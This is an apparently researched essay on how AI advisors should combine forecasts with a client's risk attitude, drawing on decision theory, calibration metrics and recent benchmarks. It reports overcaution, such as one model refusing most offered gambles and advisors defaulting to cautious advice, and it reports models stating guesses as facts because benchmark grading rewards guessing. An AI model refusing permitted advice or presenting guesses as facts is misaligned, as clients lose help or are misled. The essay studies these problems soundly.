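# Calibrated risk-taking in AI advisors for high-stakes decisions

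## Two ways that advice about a risk can be wrong

An advisor is a person or AI model that recommends an option to a client, who makes the choice. Doctors, financial planners and lawyers are advisors, and people now also ask language models which treatment to have, where to put their savings, or whether a business should sign a contract. The outcomes of these choices are uncertain, so the advice has to combine a forecast with a judgement about how much risk is worth accepting for the possible benefit. Either can be wrong while the other is right. Calibrated risk-taking requires getting both right, which takes knowledge of the world for the forecast and of the client for the judgement.

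### A choice between two treatments

In an example from Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a patient with a life-threatening condition must choose between two treatments. The treatments affect only how many years the patient has left, not how good those years will be, and the patient values each year equally.

- Treatment 1: the patient loses 2 years of life for certain.
- Treatment 2: the patient has a 10% chance of losing 18 years, and otherwise loses none.

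A recommendation here has four inputs: the options, the probabilities of their possible outcomes, the value of each outcome to the patient, and the patient's risk attitude. In this case, an outcome's value is just the number of years lost. Risk attitude is how the patient weighs worse outcomes against better ones once the probabilities are known.

The simplest way to combine these is to compare expected values, which are averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Treatment 1 has an expected loss of 2 years, and Treatment 2 has an expected loss of 0.10 × 18 + 0.90 × 0 = 1.8 years. A risk-neutral patient, who ranks options by expected value alone, chooses Treatment 2, which is better by only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If p is the chance of the bad outcome, the expected loss from Treatment 2 is 18p years, which equals 2 years when p = 2/18, or about 11.1%. This probability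 is the risk-neutral patient's decision threshold, above which Treatment 1 is the better option.

Many people would still want Treatment 1, because losing 18 years is terrible and giving up 2 years to rule that out may seem reasonable. Thoma thinks both choices are intuitively rational. The cautious patient understands the odds and values a year of life just as the other patient does.

One way to measure this caution is to find the certainty equivalent of Treatment 2, the sure loss that the patient would consider exactly as bad as that gamble. For a risk-neutral patient, it is the expected loss of 1.8 years. Suppose a more cautious patient would accept a sure loss of up to 3 years to avoid the gamble. The certainty equivalent is then a loss of 3 years, and the risk premium, which is that loss minus the expected loss, is 1.2 years. (Papers differ on the sign of the premium; here a positive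 one means caution.) The average loss is only 0.2 years greater with Treatment 1 than with Treatment 2, so even a slightly cautious patient, with a premium just above 0.2 years, should prefer Treatment 1.

Expected value leaves out a lot, including how much a bet could lose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet.

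Economists usually work with utility, a number for how much an outcome counts in a decision, and with expected utility, its probability-weighted average. Utility matters because amounts alone can mislead about a person's attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that a person who prefers a modest sure sum to a small chance of a fortune may dislike risk or may have little use for a fortune. Thoma's patient values every year equally, so only the attitude to risk can explain the patient's choice. Theorists disagree about whether to include that attitude in the utilities or keep it separate, but the patient's choice is the same either way.

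### Wrong about the odds, or wrong for the client

Suppose an advisor tells a risk-neutral patient that the chance of the bad outcome is 10%, and recommends Treatment 2. The true rate is 15%, which makes the expected loss 2.7 years. Treatment 1 was therefore the better choice, and the patient loses an average of 0.7 years by following the advice. The advisor has failed at probabilistic calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, 10 in 100 should have the event.

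Errors of this kind change who gets treated. Van Calster and colleagues describe two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Other researchers had tested both on the records of 2 million British patients. The models were almost equally good at telling higher-risk from lower-risk patients, but one of them, NICE Framingham, overestimated the risks. If treatment starts at a predicted risk of 20%, the well-calibrated model, QRISK2, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

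Suppose that the 10% figure is correct, and the advisor recommends Treatment 2 to the patient who would give up 3 years to avoid it. The advisor has every fact about the treatments right but has still given that patient bad advice. The advice fails on risk-attitude calibration, which is agreement between the risk attitude built into a recommendation and the one that ought to govern the decision. Philosophers dispute whose attitude that should be, and the client's own is the obvious candidate, but a mismatch is possible on any answer. For example, even someone who thinks risk neutrality is the only rational attitude has grounds to object to an advisor that recommends Treatment 1 at 10%.

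The two errors can also combine. In the table below, a risk-neutral party has a threshold of 11.1% and a cautious one has a threshold of 5%.

| Stated rate | True rate | Advisor's threshold | Client's threshold | Advisor recommends | Client is better served by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 11.1% | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| 10% | 15% | 11.1% | 11.1% | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |
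| 10% | 10% | 11.1% | 5% | Treatment 2 | Treatment 1 |
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 11.1% | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 10% | 15% | 5% | 5% | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |

An over-cautious advisor who understates the danger can recommend the right treatment by luck, because the two errors cancel. And when advisor and client share a threshold of 5%, risk estimates of 10% and 15% lead to the same recommendation. Anyone who grades an advisor only on its final recommendations will therefore miss some errors and mistake the cause of others.

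### Why one kind of calibration does not bring the other

A researcher can test an advisor's probabilities by following a few hundred patients to whom it gave a 10% chance of a bad outcome and checking whether about 10% of them had one. This check can't show that Treatment 2 suited a particular patient, because someone who took it and came to no harm may still have run a risk that they would have refused if they had understood the choice better. Better forecasting doesn't provide evidence that a treatment suits a patient, which has to come from the patient's answers to questions or past choices.

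Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give a formula that keeps the two matters apart. Let c_FP be the cost of acting when there was no need, and c_FN the cost of failing to act when there was. Acting has the lower expected cost once the probability reaches

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In Thoma's example, the protective action is Treatment 1. A patient who takes it needlessly loses 2 years. A patient who forgoes it and has the bad outcome loses 18 years instead of 2, a difference of 16. The threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 16), or 11.1% again. A patient with a threshold of 5% treats losing 18 years as twenty times as bad as losing 2, while a risk-neutral patient treats it as nine times as bad. The threshold does not depend on the forecast. In one of Yamin and colleagues' cases, a student may drop out, and the loss is 100 for unneeded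 support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the threshold is 9.1%. If the two losses are swapped, it becomes 90.9%. A perfectly accurate 30% forecast of dropout would justify offering support in the first case but not in the second.

Experiments can also distinguish a language model that misreads a risk from one that prefers to take more or less of it. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: assigning an urgency level to a patient, dividing a portfolio, and steering a drone through unpredictable wind. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision. Comparing decisions made at the same danger rating separates participants' willingness to take a risk from their estimate of it. The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models all fell within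 a narrow part of that range. The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, so their exact positions matter less now than how closely they clustered. If models continue to cluster this way, their default attitude will fit some clients and not others, however good their forecasts become.

A model's advice can also change when neither the odds nor the consequences do. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal rights, and worded each probability both as a chance of success and as the matching chance of failure. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and fewer than 1% of cases flipped between yes and no. Some of these models are old, and GPT-4o-mini, from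 the oldest generation, had by far the highest rate, at 63%. But GPT-5 still changed its recommendation in a third of cases.

### Advising and acting

An advisor can state only the 10% and the 18 years and leave the client to apply their own risk attitude. If the advisor says "take Treatment 2", the recommendation already includes a risk attitude. A middle course is to give conditional advice, such as "take Treatment 2 unless avoiding the gamble is worth more than about ten weeks of life to you."

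A system that acts for someone has to settle how much risk to take on their behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish chatbots, which mostly supply information for plans that people carry out, from AI agents, which take complex actions with little supervision. In their example, Nate and Kate both value an evening at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as one at a mediocre restaurant. Both know that they have a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable one and a certain table at the other. Nate takes the gamble, while Kate chooses the certain table. An assistant that books for them needs to know their attitudes to risk as well as their tastes and the odds. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, discusses higher-stakes cases, such as a robot nurse that must decide whether a symptom warrants an alarm. She argues that the standard way of designing such agents makes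 them, in the ideal case, risk-neutral in pursuit of whatever goal the designers set.

Clients can reject advice, so a mismatch between their attitude to risk and the advisor's is less dangerous than it would be if the AI acted on their behalf. How much less depends on how much they know about the basis for the advice. Someone told only "take Treatment 2" cannot tell whether the recommendation reflects good odds or the advisor's willingness to take risks, so they have little reason to reject it.

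### What makes the stakes high

Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, define high-stakes decisions as those that could cause a large financial or emotional loss and are hard to reverse, such as choosing a medical therapy or an investment policy. They find the usual arguments for a strictly rational model of choice, which leaves out psychological considerations, compelling for repeated decisions such as stock investing but weaker for one-time decisions such as critical medical ones.

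If 10,000 patients all take Treatment 2, and their outcomes are independent of one another, they will lose about 18,000 years in total, compared with exactly 20,000 under Treatment 1. At that scale Treatment 2 is almost certain to result in fewer years lost, and Thoma argues that this gives people who control the behaviour of many artificial agents at once good reason to prefer risk neutrality. But about 1,000 of those patients lose 18 years each. Although the average loss is 1.8 years, each patient loses either 18 or none, and has no later rounds in which to make up the loss.

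### The cost of refusing and of playing safe

An advisor in doubt should not automatically recommend the cautious option or say nothing. Human advisors often lean towards caution. Dana and Cain (2015), in *Advice versus choice*, report a meta-analysis of 18 studies in which people took less risk for others than for themselves, though only where losses were possible. They also cite research in which doctors chose more cautiously for their patients than for themselves, while the patients expected no difference. One explanation they offer is that cautious advice protects the advisor from blame. However, a later meta-analysis, cited in Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, found shifts towards caution in some settings and towards risk in others.

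This protection leaves the client worse off. If the chance of the bad outcome is 10%, a risk-neutral patient whose advisor always recommends Treatment 1 loses an average of 0.2 years compared with Treatment 2. If the chance is 2%, Treatment 2 has an expected loss of only 0.36 years, and the patient loses an average of more than a year and a half by taking Treatment 1 instead.

In some decisions, it isn't clear which option is more cautious. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (Bašković and Pogorelić, 2026) describes this problem in children with suspected appendicitis. Operating at the first suspicion leads to needless surgery, and in one recent ten-year cohort about one in eight appendix removals turned out to be unnecessary, but waiting risks a perforated appendix and sepsis.

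Refusing to answer does not remove the risk. The patient still has the condition and must choose with less help. Kunreuther and colleagues note that people facing life-and-death trade-offs often put off the decision or hand it to someone else, both of which they consider potentially harmful. An advisor that declines to answer makes delay more likely. Mikaelson and colleagues found very high refusal rates in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 when they offered it gambles, while most other recent models had moved close to risk neutrality. They worry that leading models are heading for one extreme or the other. Their gambles were simple bets at even odds, which are quite different from a consultation about treatment. Still, neither extreme would serve Thoma's cautious patient, who needs an advisor that will recommend Treatment 1 and can explain why.

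An advisor is sometimes right to withhold a recommendation, because no option is justified until someone has said what the outcomes are worth. Yamin and colleagues trained small models for this situation. When a prompt left out one of the losses, the correct response was to state the probability, name the missing loss and make no decision. Similarly, an advisor to the patient choosing between treatments would give the 10% figure and then ask how many years the patient would give up for certain to avoid the gamble.

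## Whether a model's probabilities are right, and whether it acts on them

A model can state a sound probability and then give advice that is inconsistent with it. Researchers therefore test both whether events happen as often as the model's probabilities imply and whether the model's decisions follow from those probabilities.

### Measures of calibration

Let p̂ be the probability that a forecaster states, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

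P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

for every value p that it states, whether that is 10% or 70%. When a language model answers factual questions, the event is usually that its own answer is right, and p̂ is its confidence in that answer.

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a forecaster is. Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot a point for each bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated forecaster lie on the diagonal. If the points for a model's confidence in its answers fall below the diagonal, the model is overconfident.

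Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |o_k − p_k|

Here n_k of the N forecasts fall in bin k, p_k is the average of those n_k forecasts, and o_k is the share of their events that happened. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, but the event happens 20% of the time after the lower forecast and 80% of the time after the higher one. Both forecasts are off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. But the ECE depends on the bins. If one wide bin holds both forecasts, the average forecast and the event rate are both 0.5, so the ECE is zero.

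The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p̂ − Y)², the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who wants the best average score should state exactly what it believes (one that is also averse to risk may shade its numbers). When the forecasts take a limited number of values, the score splits into three parts:

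Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here ō is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The sum with the plus sign measures calibration error. The sum with the minus sign is resolution, which measures how far the event rates in the different groups lie from the base rate. A forecaster increases resolution by separating high-risk cases from low-risk ones. The remaining term depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster.

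A calibrated forecaster can have zero resolution. Suppose 1,000 patients face Thoma's choice between a certain loss of 2 years and a gamble that risks a loss of 18, and 100 of them would have the bad outcome if they took the gamble. Advisor A tells every patient that the risk is 10%. Advisor B uses a blood test to tell 250 patients that their risk is 28% and the other 750 that theirs is 4%. In the smaller group 70 patients would have the bad outcome, and in the larger group 30 would, so both advisors are perfectly calibrated. A's resolution is zero and its Brier score is 0.09, while B's resolution is 0.0108 and its Brier score is 0.0792.

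That seemingly small gain matters a lot to the patients. If they are all risk-neutral, with a threshold of 11.1%, A recommends the gamble to everyone and they lose an average of 1.8 years. B recommends the certain loss to the 250 high-risk patients, which lowers the average loss to 1.04 years. A's forecast is useless for deciding who needs which treatment, and anyone who knew the base rate could have made it. A model that only gave base rates would pass any test of calibration alone, so *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats calibration and informativeness as separate properties.

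### Errors that change the decision

Calibration is still worth having because it lets a client take forecasts at face value. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows that when forecasts are calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions does better on average than treating each one as the true probability. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that this holds whatever the client stands to lose, even though calibration is a much weaker requirement than making the best possible forecast.

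When forecasts are off, the damage depends on the client's decision threshold. Take the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 that should have been 0.2 and 0.8. A client with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, since the true rates would lead to the same actions. A client with a threshold of 0.3 acts after a forecast of 0.4, although the true rate of 0.2 does not justify it. In general, let c_FP again be the cost of acting needlessly and c_FN the cost of failing to act. If the forecast and the true rate lie on opposite sides of the threshold p*, the client loses an average of

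(c_FP + c_FN) × |true rate − p*|

and if they lie on the same side, the client loses nothing, however bad the forecast is.

The two losses in Thoma's example add up to 18 years, so a risk-neutral patient who hears 10% when the true rate is 15% loses 0.7 years. A patient who hears 30% when the true rate is 60% loses nothing, because both rates are above the threshold. A small error matters only if the true risk is close to the threshold, but a large error can matter even when the true risk is far from it, and the patient then loses more.

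*Calibration Error for Decision Making* proposes a measure called Calibration Decision Loss, which takes thresholds into account, unlike ECE and the Brier score. It is the most that any client with payoffs between 0 and 1 would lose on average by acting on the forecasts without first correcting them to match the observed frequencies.

A forecaster with many clients may not know each client's threshold, the probability above which that client should act. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) matches proper scoring rules one-to-one with decision problems that have bounded payoffs, so choosing a score in effect means choosing a client. The Brier score weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally, so a good Brier score is weak evidence that forecasts suit a client whose threshold is 5%. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that optimizing any single proper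 scoring rule cannot guarantee low regret for every client, where regret is how much worse the client does than if they had taken the best single action in every case.

Their alternative, U-calibration, measures the highest regret across all bounded scoring rules. It is a weaker requirement than calibration. No client who uses the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 does worse than they would by treating every case alike, so the U-calibration error is zero. The client with a threshold of 0.3 would still gain from correcting the forecasts.

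*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines decision calibration for a chosen set of loss functions that clients might have. A client with any of these loss functions can work out their average loss from the forecasts, and cannot lower it by using the decision rule for another loss function in the set. This seems the most practical of the three ideas for an advisor that knows roughly whom it serves, such as patients with thresholds between 5% and 11.1%. The guarantee covers averages over a population, so an individual patient's forecast can still be wrong.

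### Rare disasters

When the possible loss is huge, the probability threshold for acting is usually very low, and errors in such low probabilities are hard to detect. Suppose a precaution costs a company $15,000 and prevents a loss of $1 million. A risk-neutral company should pay for it once the chance of the loss exceeds 1.5%. If the advisor's estimate is 1% and the true rate is 2%, the company skips the precaution and is $5,000 worse off on average. The same error adds only 0.0001 to the advisor's Brier score.

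A standard formula gives the number of cases needed to catch it:

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The stated rate p₀ is 1% and the true rate p₁ is 2%. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error if it exists. The required sample is about 980 cases. In 1,000 cases, a 1% risk produces about 10 disasters and a 2% risk about 20, and either count commonly varies by three or four by chance. It takes fewer than 90 cases to tell a true rate of 20% from a stated 10%, but about 10,000 to tell a true 0.2% from a stated 0.1%.

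These must all be cases in which the advisor said 1%, with known and independent outcomes. A large hospital might collect 1,000 of them, but a company considering a takeover can't, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone has the data. A clean record is also weak evidence, because if the true risk is 2%, there is still a 13% chance that 100 cases in a row will pass without a disaster.

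### How well current models forecast

Models' forecasts of ordinary public events are now very good. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) tournaments, AI systems, or bots, predict events in fields such as health, technology and geopolitics, and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

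On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A gap of 20 points means that the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, and a gap of 0.26 means about 0.3% more. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

The score depends on both calibration and resolution. Scoring close to professionals is good evidence that the bots' forecasts are useful, but it doesn't directly measure their calibration, and it can't show how reliable their forecasts of rare disasters are. The two teams had only 99 questions in common in the spring 2026 round.

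The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provides similar evidence from another benchmark, comparing AI systems with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to settle from databases, while decision-makers ask about emerging risks on which there is little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions but regards its performance on other kinds as unknown.

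Alexander's list includes conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. All advice depends on such forecasts. For example, a patient needs to know what would happen under each treatment.

A different sort of test asks about facts that are already settled. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and business. The models may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision of October 2026 that drops questions which had become too easy, reports three figures:

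- Accuracy: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- Net score: a scale from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones equally, with no penalty for declining.
- Hallucination rate: wrong answers as a share of all the questions that the model did not get right.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it didn't answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate must be around 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't show that a model has wide knowledge.

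The figure also depends on its definition. Fable 5.2 gives wrong answers to 12% of all questions, which is 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, and that the figure for the previous model fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same edit. Comparing such percentages across companies requires knowing what each company counted and what it divided by.

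These AA-Omniscience figures record whether a model answers or declines, which depends on both how sure the model is and how readily it risks being wrong. They use no stated probabilities, so they do not measure calibration in the strict sense.

### From confidence to action

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, separated the two by recording both the confidence and the decision. In their test, RiskEval, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's confidence in its answer is c, the expected score from answering is

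c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

This is at least zero, the score for abstaining, when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

So a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 50% when λ is 1, 91% when λ is 10, and 99% when λ is 100. This is the same threshold formula as for the treatments, with λ as the penalty for acting wrongly and 1 as the loss from missing a chance to be right. The net score on AA-Omniscience corresponds to λ = 1, so a model gains on average by giving any answer that is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 10, Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong answers per hundred questions would score −41, though it might have declined more often if it had known about the penalty.

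Wang and colleagues tested ten models with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (a very hard set written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt stated the penalty but not the threshold, and asked for an answer with a confidence level, or the word "abstain". The researchers calculated how often the models' decisions matched the rule, given their stated confidence. They also divided each average score by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties, and called the result normalized utility.

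The models' confidence and their rate of abstaining hardly changed as the penalty rose. Stable confidence is correct, because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be true. But to score well, a model should abstain far more often at λ = 100 than at λ = 1. The researchers also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, which made almost no difference.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at penalties of 10 or more vary a lot with the questions. The last column gives its score when the researchers enforced the rule by counting any answer with stated confidence below the threshold as an abstention.

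| Question set | Average confidence | ECE | Decisions that matched the rule | Normalized utility | With the rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 67% | 0.58 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86% | 0.09 | 16% | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K | 98% | 0.02 | 71% | 0.00 | 0.02 |

A normalized utility of −0.54 is a heavy loss. At λ = 10 it would be nearly six points per question.

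Wang and colleagues conclude that models know they might be wrong but fail to act on it. Their results on Humanity's Last Exam only weakly support the first half of that claim, because the models were too overconfident there to know their own uncertainty in any useful sense. Expected calibration error ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85 across the ten models, and GPT-5-mini's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 58 percentage points. Even with the rule imposed, all ten models scored below zero, so they would have done better never to answer.

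GPQA Diamond provides better evidence. GPT-5-mini was fairly well calibrated there, and its average confidence of 86% was below the 91% that even the mildest of these penalties required. It still answered most of the time, and imposing the rule raised its score from negative to just above zero. The model seems to have failed to act on usable confidence estimates. However, the rule is only as good as the estimates it uses. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on school mathematics, and imposing the rule there slightly lowered its score.

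### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this readiness to answer to how developers grade models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In RiskEval's terms, λ is 0, so the threshold is also 0 and any guess is worth making. The researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so it earns about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

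Kalai and colleagues compare Model A, which signals uncertainty correctly and never makes things up, with Model B, which is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. B scores higher on most benchmarks, so developers who optimize for those benchmarks will tend to produce models like B. The researchers doubt that a few more hallucination tests can outweigh this incentive, and they want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

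The argument about grading explains why models state guesses as facts, and a separate part of the paper explains why they lack the facts to begin with. Even a model trained on error-free text will make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. This is a mathematical result, while the part about grading is an argument from incentives. Those incentives clearly exist, but they can't be the full explanation, because Google and Anthropic compete on the same leaderboards and their models' hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience still range from 4% to more than 50%.

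If the scoring penalizes wrong answers heavily enough, a system that never answers can rank first. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends that benchmarks publish the abstention rate and a measure of calibration alongside the score. It also distinguishes abstaining out of ignorance from refusing a dangerous request under a safety policy, since only the first is related to confidence.

### Later tests with stated penalties

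If models guess because nobody tells them the penalty for an error, stating the penalty should help. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models in a 2026 follow-up. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarizes the results. The prompt stated a threshold and a matching scoring rule. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, which is better than the flat response in RiskEval. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still scored worse than a model that never answered.

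Moon ran a similar test on 12 versions of small open models. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The 91% rate is therefore not evidence of caution, because the models were responding to the wording of the prompt rather than to the stakes.

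In another experiment, Moon gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer. The models didn't have to estimate anything. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. This is the clearest evidence that a model's actions can fail to match its confidence, because poor estimates can't explain the result. However, the models tested were far smaller than the ones most people consult.

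*I-CALM* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5 mini. Among the answers the model gave, the share that were wrong stayed at about 42% when the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100, but fell to 28.5% when the reward for abstaining rose from 0.4 to 40. The model still answered some questions at that higher reward, even though a right answer earned only 1 point and abstaining would always have scored more.

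Models do make some use of their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without the option to abstain and then with it. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it abstained in the second much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity that represents confidence. Boosting it made the model abstain less, and suppressing it made the model abstain more.

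The models also abstained more when Kumaran and colleagues told them to apply a higher confidence threshold, but they did not apply the thresholds accurately. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%. These models are old, but their behaviour fits with the other experiments if a model's confidence determines which questions it skips, and the wording of the prompt affects how many it skips more than the stakes do.

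*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks they should carry out and tasks they should leave alone. It separately measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart, called d′, and the model's bias, called the criterion, which is positive when the model leans toward acting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same d′, at 1.78 and 1.73, but their criteria are 0.47 and 0.01. Under the usual statistical model for these measures, GPT-5.5 would wrongly act in about 34% of the cases where it should hold back, and Opus 4.7 in about 20%. GPT-5.5 would also carry out more of the tasks that it should. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion of 0.13, so the newer model is both better at telling the tasks apart and more inclined to act.

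One response is to train the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a given threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule for this. At a threshold of 85%, the model earns 0.15 for a right answer and loses 0.85 for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile only above 85% confidence. The paper notes that this rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates its chance of being right accurately. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains models to rank their answers by confidence, so that a user can choose an acceptable error rate and have the model answer as many questions as possible within it. Moon trained a small model on some thresholds and found that it did not consistently follow others.

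Alternatively, software can decide whether to answer, as it did under Wang and colleagues' rule. The model supplies a confidence level, and the software compares it with the client's threshold, so abstention necessarily rises with the threshold. In Moon's tests, this worked well at a threshold of 50% when the confidence levels had been corrected using questions of the same kind. When Moon took the correction from one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at 75% than simply offering the words "I abstain". A client therefore needs a record of the model's past answers to questions like their own. With a threshold of 99%, they need about 1,000 answers at that confidence level to tell a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 98% of the time.

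## Three formal accounts of risk attitude

A client's decision threshold depends on their attitude to risk as well as on what they stand to lose. An advisor needs a formula to infer from one of a client's risky choices what that client would want in another. Expected utility theory, risk-weighted expected utility and prospect theory each provide one. All three start from the same outcomes and probabilities but represent caution in different parts of the formula, so they can give the same answer for one choice and different answers for the next.

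### Expected utility

Expected utility theory ranks options by

EU = Σ p_i × u(x_i)

where p_i is the probability of outcome x_i and u(x_i) is its utility. All the caution is in the shape of u. If the curve flattens as outcomes improve, a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away, and a sure thing beats a gamble with the same average.

Take the patient who would give up 3 years for certain to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18. One utility function that fits is

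u = −(years lost)^1.285

This gives Treatment 2 a utility of −4.10, the same as a sure loss of 3 years. Treatment 1, the sure loss of 2 years, has a utility of −2.44, so the patient prefers it. The patient's threshold falls from the risk-neutral 11.1% to 5.9%.

But the curve implies that the eighteenth lost year is worse than the first, whereas this patient values every year equally. If utility measures only how much someone values an outcome, u must be a straight line, and the theory requires choosing Treatment 2. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that philosophers often interpret utility this way. To allow for the patient's caution, one must treat utility as whatever number reproduces the patient's choices, but the curve then combines how much the patient values the years with how much they dislike risk.

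In an example from Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Alice and Bob both prefer $50 to a coin flip for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory gives both of them the same kind of curve, so an advisor that knew only their curves could not predict how their choices would differ if circumstances changed. If the fare rose to $100, Alice should take the coin flip and Bob still wouldn't.

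### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak, a philosopher, separates the two motives. Her theory builds on earlier work by the economist John Quiggin and adds a risk function r(p), which sets how much weight a person gives to a chance p of doing better than the worst case. For a gamble with two outcomes,

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and never falls in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's standard example of a cautious person has r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25.

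Treatment 2 has a worst case of losing 18 years and a 90% chance of doing 18 years better than that. For a patient with r(p) = p², it is worth

−18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42 years

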